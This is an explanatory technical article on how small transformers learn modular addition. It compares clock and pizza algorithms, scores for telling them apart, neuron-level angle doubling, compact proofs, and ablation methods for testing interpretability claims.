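Gradient symmetricity depends on more than a network's outputs. Calculating it requires the embeddings, and the score describes how the network would respond to vectors that don't correspond to any token. Two networks with identical logit tables can therefore have different scores. For example, a network could find the midpoint of the two embeddings, rescale it to length 1, and then double its angle. Its logits would exactly match the clock's on every question, but its score would be 1 because it still starts by adding the embeddings.

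### Distance irrelevance

The second score, distance irrelevance, uses only the correct logits. It compares their spread among questions with the same difference between a and b with their spread over all questions:

$$q = \frac{\dfrac{1}{59}\displaystyle\sum_{d} \text{std}_i\big(L(i,\, i+d,\, 2i+d)\big)}{\text{std}_{a,b}\big(L(a,b,a+b)\big)}$$

In an ideal pizza, all questions with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the numerator and the score are both zero. In an ideal clock, every correct logit is the same, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the score is undefined. A high score in a real network must therefore come from variation that the clock formula doesn't predict.

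After circle isolation, some of this variation in Model B's correct logits followed the sum a + b, which Zhong and colleagues did not expect. They conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but compares the result with the candidates imperfectly when only one circle remains. If correct logits depended only on a + b, the score would be exactly 1, because the 59 questions with any given difference include every possible sum once. Random noise added separately to each question's correct logit would also give a score close to 1. A high score therefore shows that distance explains little of the variation, but not that the network multiplies.

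Model A had a q of 0.17 and Model B had a q of 0.85. Zhong and colleagues report that q is typically between 0 and 0.4 for pizzas and between 0.4 and 1 for clocks. Distance can account for at most 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B.

High distance irrelevance isn't enough to identify a clock. In networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues joined the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them, and passed the result through a single layer of neurons. These networks generally had very high distance irrelevance. The isolated circles of one such network gave a pattern similar to the clock's but not the same, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain it.

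A low score can also mislead. Suppose a network's logits were 99% ideal clock and 1% ideal pizza. The clock part would add the same constant to every correct logit, so all the variation would come from the pizza part and the score would be 0. Zhong and colleagues think hybrids of the two algorithms may exist, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

Using both scores gives some protection against misclassifying hybrids, since the clock part of a hybrid would lower its gradient symmetricity. When the scores conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1.

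### Varying attention and width

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between Models A and B. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. A rate of 0 gives Model A's constant attention and a rate of 1 gives Model B's ordinary attention. (Yip and colleagues describe the scale the other way round.)

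At a width of 128, one-layer networks changed from pizzas to clocks as the attention rate increased. When width also varied from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate before clocks became dominant, and the boundary between pizzas and clocks was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because a head still gives each position a single number as its weight. The pattern fits this explanation, but they did not test it separately. Similar changes appeared when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, added an equals sign to the input, or gave a and b separate embeddings.

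The boundary plots include only networks that answered every validation question correctly and whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. Among the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, 34% formed such circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Many of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms for future study.

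The attention rate also changes the odds of each algorithm without fully determining which one a network learns. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with ordinary attention and width 1,024 that counts as a pizza by their criteria, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Its symmetricity is better evidence of a learned pizza than Model A's, because ordinary attention doesn't force the two gradients to match. Another network with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually faded. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later calculated both scores over all inputs for hundreds of networks, neither score always separated networks with constant attention from those with learned attention.

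## What the inside of the same networks showed

Later work on the neurons made the distinction that Zhong and colleagues had drawn between pizzas and clocks less clear. A network with constant attention can produce logits that look like a clock's, and the neurons in networks with learned attention mostly receive a sum of two points, as they do in a pizza.

### Clock-like logits from a pizza network

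Yip and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with constant attention that adds modulo 59. It has 512 neurons and four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. The clock formula fits its logits better than the pizza formula does, even though constant attention can only add the two numbers' vectors. To find out why, they split each neuron's ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{|x|}{2}$$

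The two halves, x/2 and |x|/2, add up to x when x is positive and cancel when x is negative. The neurons reach the logits through a linear map, so each logit is also the sum of a part from the linear halves and a part from the absolute-value halves. The absolute-value part could therefore be fitted on its own. R² here is the share of variance that the best-fitting version of a formula explains.

| Quantity fitted | R² of the clock formula | R² of the pizza formula |
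|---|---|---|
| Complete logits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Part from the absolute-value halves | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The absolute-value halves therefore do produce pizza logits, and the rest of the network makes the total look like a clock.

### How the neurons double an angle

The pizza algorithm's midpoint lies in the direction s = w(a+b)/2, at a signed distance r = cos(w(a−b)/2) from the centre of the circle. Yip and colleagues worked out from the weights how the neurons turn s into 2s, the angle of the answer.

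Each neuron measures how far the midpoint lies in one direction, so its input is proportional to r cos(s + φᵢ), where φᵢ is the neuron's own angle. For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input. The neuron's output weights also form a wave over the candidate answers, cos(wc + ψᵢ). Nothing in the architecture ties the output angle ψᵢ to the input angle φᵢ, but after training ψᵢ was almost exactly twice φᵢ, with an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12. The neurons at one frequency therefore contribute

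$$L_k(a,b,c) \approx \sum_i v_i\,\text{ReLU}\big[r\cos(s+\phi_i)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the neuron's overall strength.

At frequency 12 the angles φᵢ spread fairly evenly around the circle, with an average gap of 0.054 radians, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. A sum over that many angles approximates an integral, just as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Suppose that r is positive, take it outside the sum, and write θ for s + φ. The integral is then

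$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos(2\theta + wc - 2s)\,d\theta = \cos(wc-2s)\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos 2\theta\,d\theta$$

The angle-addition identity also gives a term in sin 2θ, but that term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. ReLU(cos θ) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, so the remaining integral is

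$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \frac{2}{3}$$

Since 2s = w(a+b), the result is ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)). The neurons take in half the answer's angle, w(a+b)/2, and produce a wave at the full angle, w(a+b).

If r is negative, ReLU keeps the opposite half of the circle. Adding π to θ reduces this to the previous case and changes 2θ by a full turn, so the integral stays the same. It therefore depends only on |r|, which is why the pizza formula contains |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| from the original pizza paper, together with its copy rotated by 45°, is the same sum with only eight neurons.

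Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from other seeds to see how general this was. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten neurons. Of the 100, 78 had output angles close to double the input angles at every key frequency, but only 54 had roughly even spacing by the paper's criterion.

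### A second wave at twice the frequency

The inputs of most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. Neurons at frequency 12 have one at 24, for example, and neurons at 22 have one at 15, because 44 and 15 add up to 59 and so describe the same wave. Its angle is about 2φᵢ + π, which gives the input an extra term proportional to

$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b)+2\phi_i\big)$$

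This term passes through the linear half of ReLU, where the main wave has no effect. As φ goes once around the circle, the main wave completes one cycle and the output weights complete two, so their product averages to zero. The extra wave also completes two cycles, so it survives the sum and adds a multiple of

$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the companion formula that Zhong and colleagues had derived for their weaker circles. With β for the companion's strength relative to the main term, the logits at one frequency become

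$$L_k \approx \Big[\,\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big| - \beta\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\Big]\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The companion adds most where the main term is weakest, and even a modest companion is enough to reverse which formula fits the logits better. If β were 0.37 at every frequency, the clock formula would explain 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%, the values Yip and colleagues measured. The factor in square brackets would then stay between 0.37 and 0.71, whereas without a companion it ranges from 0 to 1.

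### Whether circle isolation hid the companion

Circle isolation would hide a companion of any strength, because the companion is a separate circle and the procedure deletes the components that contain it. The fits that favoured the pizza formula by 99% to 75% therefore describe a network without its companions.

Zhong and colleagues knew about these circles but judged them unimportant because deleting them barely lowered the accuracy of Model A, their constant-attention network. But a companion can change which formula fits the logits while changing almost none of the predicted answers, so accuracy is a poor measure of its importance. They did not report how well either formula fits Model A's complete logits, which would have tested this directly.

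Distance irrelevance would not have revealed a strong companion either. The correct logits in the formula above depend only on a − b, so the score is 0 with or without one.

Model A may have had only weak companions, though. Its weight decay was 2, compared with 0.01 in Yip and colleagues' networks, and Zhong and colleagues suspected that weight decay shrinks companions late in training. The difference in weight decay could explain the two studies' different conclusions, but neither study varied weight decay alone to test this.

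### Scoring an explanation with a proof

A good fit shows that a formula resembles a network's behaviour on the inputs tested. Wu and colleagues used a harder test, compact proofs, on their permutation networks. This tests whether an explanation can be used to guarantee the behaviour with less work than testing every input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers with one attention head and no MLP. The task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks solve it by attending about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, then copying whatever they attend to.

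A proof consists of a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The explanation helps researchers choose which inputs the program can group together and which calculations it can skip. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever would lower accuracy the most.

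They wrote 102 such programs and ran them on 151 networks. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, which let it check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
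| Sub-cubic | The account of attention and copying as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

An explanation therefore gets two scores: how much computation the proof requires and how tight its guarantee is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science, values compact proofs because they measure simplicity and accuracy together. However, a weak guarantee is hard to interpret, because small unexplained errors in different parts of a network may cancel in practice, but a proof that cannot show this must allow for them adding up. Gross and colleagues identify this as a main obstacle to the method.

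Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the integral by bounding the difference between the sum over neurons and the true area under the curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the error of each rectangle is limited by its width and by the distance between the rectangle and its neuron's angle. Adding up these limits, along with the error from output angles that are not exactly double the input angles, gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c. The calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the network on any question.

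| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from checking every case | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These errors are fractions of the average size of the integral, so a limit of 1 would guarantee nothing better than predicting zero. All four limits are below 1, so the integral account gives some information about the network that holds on every input. The limits are also more than ten times the actual errors. Having too many rectangles on one stretch of the curve partly makes up for having too few on the next, and Yip and colleagues had no way to include this in the proof without much more computation.

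The guarantee covers only the absolute-value halves of the neurons. It supports the account of how the neurons double an angle, but it does not guarantee the network's accuracy and can't show which formula best describes the complete logits.

### One template for several architectures

Yip and colleagues looked only at constant attention. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with constant and learned attention and networks with no attention at all, each with one to four layers. In every architecture, a sine in a plus a sine in b closely fitted the inputs of the first layer's neurons:

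$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi^L) + \cos(wb + \phi^R)$$

They call this a simple neuron. It contains no products of a and b, although Nanda and colleagues included products in their description of neurons. Both descriptions can be right if the first is of a neuron's input and the second is of its activity after ReLU, because ReLU turns a sum of waves into a mixture that includes products. In deeper transformers, some neurons after the first layer also needed a wave in a + b. Weaker second frequencies appeared in the first layer of narrower networks and faded as width increased, so the companions that Yip and colleagues found may matter less in wide networks.

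McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one strategy, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, if no two of several numbers share a factor greater than 1, the remainders modulo each of them determine the remainder modulo their product. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must leave 10 when divided by 91. Each remainder narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set, and only one number from 0 to 90 belongs to both sets.

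A prime such as 59 has no factors, so a network can't use the theorem directly. It can still use each frequency to narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. At frequency 3, for instance, the neighbours of 17 are 37 and 56, because a step of 20 in either direction moves a number by just 1/59 of a turn (3 × 20 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59). For the three main frequencies of Model A, the numbers within two places of 17 are:

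| Frequency | Numbers within two places of 17 on the circle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36, 56, 17, 37, 57 |
| 17 | 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 |
| 44 | 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 |

Only 17 is in all three sets, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. Each frequency raises the logits of the numbers near the answer on its own circle, and the right answer has the highest logit because every frequency raises it. The network doesn't explicitly intersect the sets.

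Part of this account follows from the shape of the neurons. A wave is positive over half of its cycle, so any ReLU neuron whose input is a single wave is active on one arc of the circle, and an arc is an approximate coset. Finding arcs therefore adds little evidence once the waves are established. An experiment with modulus 66 is more informative because 66 is composite, and some frequencies therefore divide the numbers into exact cosets. All the architectures learned those frequencies more often than others, as the analogy with the theorem predicts.

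The template is also broad enough to include both clocks and pizzas. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different circuits might carry out the template's steps. Their result unifies the two algorithms at a high level but doesn't show that the neurons do the same thing in both.

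Some of the similarity may come from training rather than from a shared way of adding. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) analyses why networks that learn modular addition arrange numbers in circles. When there are many possible answers, arranging the output weights in a high-dimensional shape lowers the loss only slightly more than a circle does, while weight decay penalises the extra dimensions heavily. In this analysis, the output weights form a circle first and cause the embeddings to align with it. Two networks could therefore both have circles in their embeddings and output weights, yet combine the numbers differently in between.

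### The same disc in both architectures

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the stronger claim that constant and learned attention lead to the same computation at the neurons. Their argument starts from the simple neuron. If its two phases are equal, so that the neuron treats a and b alike, the input becomes

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

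Every neuron at that frequency receives a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Across all pairs, these sums fill a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons receive four quantities that keep a and b on separate circles, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would give the neurons only cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which form a single circle. No sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can produce these, so a network made of simple neurons can't be a clock in its first layer.

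They tested this on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one a pizza and the other a clock. In a group of neurons at one frequency from each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and both plots showed a disc. The neurons in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle, and less active as the distance grew. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as the distinguishing feature of a pizza.

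The paper then compares 703 networks from each of four architectures. For each neuron, it records the pair (a, b) that activates the neuron most and the centre of the neuron's activity over all pairs. If the phases are equal, both points lie on the line a = b. Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions, measures how different the architectures are. The last two columns give the same measure for the two older scores. "Added" and "joined" are networks without attention that add the two embeddings or join them end to end.

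| Architectures compared | Peak activity | Centre of activity | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Added and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Added and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Joined and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Joined and learned attention | 0.172 | 0.195 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

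The values come from the paper's appendix. A figure caption gives slightly smaller distances, 0.024 for constant attention and 0.018 for learned attention. One passage seems to give 703 as the total number of networks, but the appendix states more than once that 703 is the number for each architecture.

Constant and learned attention are the most similar pair on all four measures. This is good evidence that learned attention doesn't usually produce a pure clock, but it doesn't show that the two architectures are equivalent. Every difference in the table is statistically significant, and the gap between constant and learned attention on gradient symmetricity is labelled extremely strong in the table. But the accompanying text describes the two as very close on every metric. A fairer summary is that the groups differ clearly but overlap, so the score can't reliably classify a single network.

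This distance measure levels off once two groups stop overlapping, so the large values for the "added" networks show that these networks are distinct from the transformers, but not how far apart the two groups are. The two kinds of transformer also had different learning rates and weight decay, which could have made them look more different or more alike than the difference in attention alone would.

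The appendix also reports that some first-layer neurons in the networks with learned attention carry a wave in a + b on top of the simple sum. Attention must have created this wave by multiplying, the step that defines a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak source of non-linearity. Their proof that clocks can't occur doesn't apply to these neurons, because it assumes every neuron is simple. Nanda and colleagues had also found two attention heads whose outputs contained products.

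If two principal components explain 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, the product terms account for at most about 1%. They could still affect the logits if the output weights amplified them. The paper does not report what happens to the logits without these terms.

### When two networks run the same algorithm

Researchers have not agreed on how to describe these results. In June 2026, Nguyen still cited the clock and the pizza as proof that the task has more than one algorithmic solution, and in the same review of earlier work cited the account that unifies them.

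The disagreement is partly about the level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows why any definition of "the same algorithm" has to specify that level. Useful comparisons lie between two extremes. At the most detailed level, only networks with identical weights match, while at the least detailed, which treats a network as a single step from input to output, all networks with the same outputs match.

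Under one proposed definition, two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Testing this doesn't require knowing either explanation. The test makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's and back. If a network's own variants are no more similar to it than the other network is, the method treats the two networks as running the same algorithm.

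The researchers checked the method on a task with known answers. They designed six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The score can therefore show partial similarity, unlike a choice between "clock" and "pizza". In practice, however, the method can make valid variants only if researchers have already correctly identified which parts don't matter.

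Sun and Toneva did not test modular addition, but their measure would probably classify networks that join the two embeddings differently than Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because adding the two points is a linear map that turns the torus into the disc. No linear map turns the disc back into the torus, since the sum of two points doesn't determine which point belongs to which number. A measure that requires maps in both directions would treat the disc and the torus as different.

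What to call Yip and colleagues' network also depends on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues defined the pizza algorithm by its pattern of logits, and under that definition the network is closer to a clock. But its neurons add two points and double the angle, so its computation is a pizza with a correction. The logit formula is better for predicting how confident the network will be on a given question, while the account of the neurons is better for predicting the effect of deleting the circle at twice a key frequency. That account implies that confidence will fall most for inputs on nearly opposite sides of the main circle.

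## Ablation: removing a part and measuring the output

A formula can fit a neuron closely even if the network's answers don't depend on that neuron. Ablation tests whether they do.

### What to remove, what to put in its place and what to measure

The removed part can be an attention head, a neuron, a direction (a weighted sum of neuron activities) or a Fourier frequency. In modular addition, a single neuron is usually too small a unit to remove. Nanda and colleagues assigned 44 neurons to frequency 14, so removing one would leave 43 with much the same function.

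Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common replacements and add the last one in this table:

| Method | Value put in place of the part's activity |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a matched input that lacks the information relevant to the task |
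| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss |

Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching and depends on carefully paired inputs. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

The choice of measurement matters just as much. In the idealised sum of five cosines for p = 113, with every weight set to 10, removing frequency 52 cuts the right answer's lead from 24 to below 8. Accuracy stays at 100%, but the loss rises by a factor of millions, so whether frequency 52 appears dispensable or essential depends on which of the two is measured.

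### Why zero can mislead

Suppose a component's activity h is always close to 10, and a later neuron computes ReLU(h + s − 8), where s is a signal from elsewhere in the network that is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer. Normally the neuron's activity is about 3 or 1, so the signal gets through. If a researcher sets h to zero, the neuron's input becomes −7 or −9, and ReLU turns both into 0. The network loses s, although h carried no information about it. Replacing h with its average of 10 would have done almost no damage.

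Nanda and colleagues' network contains a real example. The vector at "=" is the same for every question, so the direct route that carries it past the attention heads carries no information about a or b. Yet setting that route to zero raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 19.1. The network needs the vector only as a constant that keeps the neurons in their usual range. Mean ablation would have replaced the vector with itself, leaving the output unchanged.

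A very high loss after an ablation is a warning sign that the loss reflects more than missing information. A network with no information about the question can still give all 113 answers equal probability, for a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. Setting the attention heads' outputs to zero raised the loss to 24.3. Without the heads, a and b can't reach the last position, so the logits are the same for every question. The missing information accounts for only 4.73 of the loss, and the rest arises because those fixed logits strongly favour some answers.

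*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference by splitting a part's activity into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The two should therefore agree when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the performance drops from the two methods had correlations of at least 0.988 in five language models with averages near zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often clearly different from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

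Sager and colleagues encountered this problem in networks that add modulo 31. Under one training method, 20 to 50 of the 256 neurons in the first layer were active on every question and added a constant offset to the logits. Zero ablation made these neurons look highly important, but replacing each one's activation with its average changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the average can also be an unnatural value. In modular addition, the average of all the numbers' points on a circle is the centre, where no number lies. If a researcher moves a's point to the centre of every circle in an ideal clock network, every product of coordinates becomes zero, the logits are flat, and the loss is 4.73. In an ideal pizza network, the same change puts the midpoint halfway between the centre and b's point.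 Its direction is wb, which the neurons double to 2wb, so the network would answer 2b, as if the question had been b + b.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson call the loss of information deletion, and they call the second effect, in which a replacement misleads the rest of the network, spoofing. Resampling a's point would cause severe spoofing, because the network would confidently answer a different question. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson choose the constant that does least damage:

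$$r^* = \arg\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss on input } x \text{ when the part's activity is } r\big]$$

A random replacement drawn independently of the input can't do better than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Researchers have to search for the best constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

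Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 Small using indirect object identification. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something away, the model has to supply the name "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

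They acknowledge that some spoofing can remain. In an ideal pizza network, for example, whatever constant replaces a's point, the midpoint can be at the centre of a circle for at most one value of b, so the network still favours some answer for every other b.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary if removing it damages performance. It is sufficient if the network still performs well without any other parts of the same kind. Neither property implies the other. If a network has two copies of a circuit, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. Conversely, the embedding of *a* is necessary for adding *a* and *b*, but it isn't sufficient.

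Sager and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Fourier frequencies in the first layer's input weights. They ranked the 15 frequencies by strength, kept or removed the strongest ones, and did the same with frequencies chosen at random. These are the resulting accuracies on unseen questions for the standard training method:

| Number of frequencies | Keep the strongest | Keep random ones | Remove the strongest | Remove random ones |
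|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

The random columns are needed to interpret the others. Accuracy is 100% with the twelve strongest frequencies and 90% with twelve random ones, a gap of only 10 points. With eight frequencies the gap is 39 points, which is much stronger evidence.

The size of a drop also depends on how training distributes the computation across neurons. Sager and colleagues trained other networks with a method that gives every neuron an equally large learning signal. Their checks found the same kind of periodic computation, but removing the four strongest frequencies left accuracy at 73% instead of 44%. These networks were also more robust to random deletion of neurons. A difference in robustness to ablation therefore doesn't show that two networks use different algorithms.

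### Ablations of the modular addition network

Nanda and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency in their main network, working on the logits, the neurons and the attention heads.

| Change | Where it acts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies | Finished logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | Neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
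| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies | Neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only ten directions | Neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | Neurons | 5.27 |
| Replace the softmax with a straight-line fit | Attention heads | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

For the logits, they took the Fourier transform over a and b and set one frequency at a time to zero. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. Removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%, but the starting loss was tiny. Raising the correct answer's logit by 1.2 relative to the others on every question would have the same effect.

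Four more networks trained from different seeds showed the same pattern. Removing their key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11, worse than guessing. Keeping only their key frequencies lowered their losses from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Filtering the finished logits doesn't test any internal step, because it edits the output after the network has computed it and requires only the logit table. The result also doesn't depend on the algorithm, since a perfect lookup table would still answer correctly if only five of its frequencies were kept.

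*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* shows that a successful ablation can be weak evidence about the neurons. One network in the paper kept an accuracy of 99.98% when its logits were restricted to five frequencies, although the dominant frequencies explained at most about 54% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

Projecting the neurons' activity onto ten directions does intervene inside the network. These directions are the weighted sums of neurons that feed the sine and cosine of each key frequency in the logits. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, slightly worse than guessing. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network achieves its low loss using only these directions.

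The conclusion is sound, but it concerns the last step of the computation and largely follows from the output weights, which consist almost entirely of ten waves. The projection confirms which sums of neurons the logits depend on, but it does not test how the neurons came to contain waves in a + b.

Replacing the softmax in the attention heads with a linear function slightly improved the loss, so the softmax's curvature isn't important. This supports the account in which a head's attention is a simple wave that multiplies the content it copies. Fixing each head's attention to a and b at its average of about one half would test the clock algorithm more directly, because the heads could then add but not multiply. If the loss stayed low, any multiplication in the heads would be unnecessary.

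### Restricted and excluded loss

Repeating these ablations at many points in training can show when the final algorithm forms. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only their constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls when those frequencies become sufficient for good answers.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It rises when the network comes to need those frequencies even for questions it had already memorised.

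The two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes over the training data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls suddenly |

Accuracy on unseen questions did not improve during the first 9,400 passes, but for most of that time the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the periodic method. Accuracy then improved suddenly when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. In a network trained without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose.

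The measures use the finished network's key frequencies, so they can't be used to predict grokking. As a partial solution, Nanda and colleagues suggest removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and recording the largest loss. This gave broadly similar curves, but they still had no way to predict when grokking would happen.

Restricted loss is also safer than restricted accuracy, because the filter can itself produce some of the generalisation. Suppose a network has stored its training answers and gives flat logits to every other question. The training questions whose answer is c all lie on the line a + b = c. A wave in a + b has the same value all along that line, so the filter spreads the stored answers to the unseen questions on it. The right answer would then have the highest logit for nearly every unseen question, but by so little that the loss would stay close to that of guessing.

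Real networks may not behave like this, since their logits on unseen questions are not flat. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) calculated restricted and excluded accuracy for a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 197. Both closely tracked accuracy on unseen questions, so neither gave an early warning. The rise in excluded accuracy is surprising because it suggests that the network could often choose the right answer without its dominant frequencies.

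### Rebuilding a network from its phases

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) went further than filtering and replaced all of a network's weights with ideal waves. The networks add modulo 97 and have one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention. Some were trained with up to 30% of the labels wrong. At 30%, validation accuracy was only 0.40%, below the 1.03% expected from guessing.

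The procedure, published in March 2026, has three steps:

1. For each neuron, find the strongest frequency in its weights for a.
2. Record the phase (the position of the wave's peak) of the strongest wave in its weights for a, for b and for the candidate answers.
3. Replace the input weights with square waves, which switch between +1 and −1, and the output weights with cosines, using the recorded frequency and phases. Set all the amplitudes to 1 and the biases to 0.

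The rebuilt networks answered 95.8% of the questions correctly. Swaroop also rebuilt networks trained on clean labels, using their weights from when they first reached 99% accuracy on the training questions. The originals got almost no unseen questions right, while the rebuilt versions got 85.2%.

The procedure works because the weights make a neuron's output phase close to the sum of its two input phases. A network of 256 neurons with this relation, built from scratch with random input phases, scored 98.5%. The 95.8% is therefore mainly evidence that training had established the relation. As a control, Swaroop applied the procedure to random weights and got about 1/97, so the procedure doesn't create the relation by itself.

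The rebuilt networks' scores are strong evidence that the original weights contained most of what was needed to add. They don't show that the original networks were adding, since those networks got nearly everything wrong. Rebuilding also removed whatever was hiding the useful structure. When Swaroop kept the learned amplitudes and biases, the early networks' scores fell from 67–86% to 37–63%.

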